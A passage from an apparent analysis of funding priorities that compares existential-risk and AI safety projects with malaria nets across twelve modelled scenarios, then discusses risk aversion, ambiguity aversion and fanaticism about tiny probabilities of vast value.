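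| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Basis points per $1 billion if good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Healthy years per $1,000 | Value with slight aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 | Negative |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47 | Negative |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 | Negative |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 | Positive |
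| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 | Negative |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374 | Positive or near zero |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 | Models disagree |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422 | Negative |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 | Negative |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 | Positive |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 | Positive |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 500–1,000 | 55 | 6,320 | Negative |

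For comparison, malaria nets from the Against Malaria Foundation add 19.1 healthy years per $1,000. Every scenario except the first has a higher average, but Duffy considers differences smaller than tenfold too small to support a conclusion. By that standard, a project must reduce risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to clearly beat nets. Campaigns to free hens from cages add 1,132 years per $1,000 under Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can feel, more than the first nine scenarios, but only 73 under much lower estimates.

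Duffy's figures imply that a project is as cost-effective as malaria nets if it costs about $6 billion per basis point. This is close to the $4 billion calculated earlier by counting only deaths among people now alive. The figures also imply that an averted catastrophe would have destroyed nearly all the years within the horizon. If catastrophes came halfway through the horizon on average, the benefits would be about half as large.

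Duffy rates the first two scenarios as extremely plausible, the next three as plausible, the next four as possible and the last three as implausible. Scenario 10 is in the implausible group partly because it removes 50 to 150 basis points per $1 billion, more than existential risk researchers usually estimate. The invented testing and treaty programmes from the start of the analysis have claimed effects of 50 and 100 basis points per $1 billion, and Sempere's average for past safety research is 136. Either the range Duffy considers plausible is too low or these estimates are much too high, and a funder should ask any applicant with similar figures to explain the difference. Programmes A and B are less extreme. Each raises the chance of surviving the next century by about 7.5 basis points for $1 billion, like a success in scenario 7 or 8.

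### Aversion to risk and ambiguity

In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about this research, Clatterbuck (2024) separates three attitudes that people often call risk aversion. Some people give extra weight to avoiding the worst states of the world. Others dislike the risk that their own money will achieve nothing or do harm. Still others dislike acting on unknown probabilities, an attitude economists call ambiguity aversion.

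Aversion to making no difference changes Duffy's results most. A successful $100 million project that removes 5 basis points per $1 billion has a one-in-20,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The money nearly always makes no difference, so a little extra weight on the rare cases of harm can cancel the rare cases of success. All seven scenarios where any effect has a 45% chance of being harmful become negative. Scenario 9 is worth more than 40 times as much as malaria nets on average, but falls to about −500 weighted units per $1,000.

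A simpler rule than Duffy's is to give harm more weight than benefit, and it shows why the chance of harm matters so much. In scenario 1, the project has an 11% chance of reducing the risk and a 9% chance of raising it. If a backfire does half as much harm as a success does good, the project becomes negative for anyone who counts harm at least two and a half times as heavily as benefit. In scenario 4, the chances are 81% and 9%. If a backfire there does a third as much harm as a success does good, the project becomes negative only for someone who counts harm more than 27 times as heavily as benefit.

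Scenario 7 is clearly positive under one model and negative under the other. The negative result is probably an error or random noise in the simulation, because scenarios 4, 6 and 10 have the same chances of success and harm and none of them is negative. It also contradicts Duffy's own statement that projects with a 90% chance of a good effect can withstand slight aversion.

Ambiguity aversion is less severe, because Duffy's version gives credit for lowering the probability of catastrophe even if none would have occurred. At the higher level tested, only scenarios 1, 2, 9 and 12 become negative. These combine a low chance of having any effect with a high chance that the effect is harmful. Aversion to the worst outcomes makes existential risk work look better relative to other causes, but the same four scenarios become negative if the evaluator is also strongly ambiguity averse.

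Clatterbuck warns that the worst state may be long survival under an AI dictatorship, or in some other condition where many people suffer, rather than extinction. Someone who mainly wants to avoid that outcome might do better to improve the future than to make survival more likely. Clatterbuck also speculates that AI governance and evaluation work would do well under all three attitudes, while a pause in AI development would be riskier because it might let less careful developers get ahead.

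It is doubtful that a funder should care about personally making the difference. Suppose one project gains 3 years if regulators are competent and loses 1 if they are not, while another does the reverse. A funder who counts harm four times as heavily as benefit would reject each project on its own, but together they gain 2 years in either case. Someone who cares about the world should therefore assess the whole set of projects, including those that other funders support. Clatterbuck has become less inclined to weigh harm this way, but more inclined towards ambiguity aversion after seeing how many results depended on the precise values chosen for unknown quantities.

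Duffy lists other limits. Many inputs are guesses, and the evaluation leaves out diminishing returns, the timing of risk reductions and mixed portfolios. The assumption that every project does good on average favours existential risk work, while the assumption that bed nets have few harmful side effects favours bed nets. Still, the evaluation shows that AI safety work can compete with global health even if the future is not enormous, provided it has a realistic chance of removing a few basis points of risk per $1 billion and a low chance of making matters worse.

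### Tiny probabilities of vast value

When an evaluation includes the distant future, expected value can depend on possibilities that almost everyone considers remote. Halving a benefit's probability and doubling its size leaves its expected value unchanged, so a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be worth as much as a large benefit for certain. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for a willingness to accept this reasoning however small the probability becomes.

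For example, suppose a funder comparing programmes A and B is almost sure that the post-peril hazard is 0.1% a year, at which A is better. The funder also gives a one-in-a-million probability to a hazard of one in a billion a year. This possibility adds about 0.8 years to A's expected gain and 1.2 to B's, which is enough to put B ahead. If the probability were one in ten million, A would stay ahead. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those two probabilities, but the funder has to choose one before using expected value to rank the programmes.

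This is a strong reason to distrust such a ranking. Clatterbuck makes the same complaint about estimates in which nearly all the value comes from a one-in-a-million chance that could as easily be one in a billion. Relying on such estimates is also dangerous in practice, because anyone who wants a grant can describe a larger future. Sarma and colleagues note that appealing to catastrophic tail risks can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

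Those who accept fanaticism reply that the alternatives are worse. One alternative is to ignore every probability below some limit, such as one in a million. Programme A, at $1 billion, has about a one-in-1,200 chance of making the difference between security and permanent loss, well above the limit. If the funder divides it into 10,000 equal grants, each has about a one-in-12-million chance. Under this rule, the funder would accept the programme as a whole but reject every grant in it. Any limit also means treating two nearly equal probabilities very differently if they fall on opposite sides of it. And someone who always accepts a slightly lower chance of a much larger benefit will reach the fanatical conclusion through a series of such trades.

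The divided programme shows that a small probability is not objectionable in itself. One vote or one safety inspection rarely changes an outcome, but people can estimate what many of them achieve together. The one-in-a-million hazard is different because it is a guess about what kind of future is possible, and funding more programmes does not make that guess more reliable. A funder can therefore accept small chances of success and still refuse to base a decision on an unsupported guess about the size of the future.

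The evaluator can rank the programmes with and without the most extreme possibilities and report the share of each programme's value that comes from them. If the ranking stays the same, the dispute over fanaticism does not affect the grant. If it changes, the funder has to decide whether to act on a possibility for which there is almost no evidence, and the evaluator should tell the funder this rather than report only an average.
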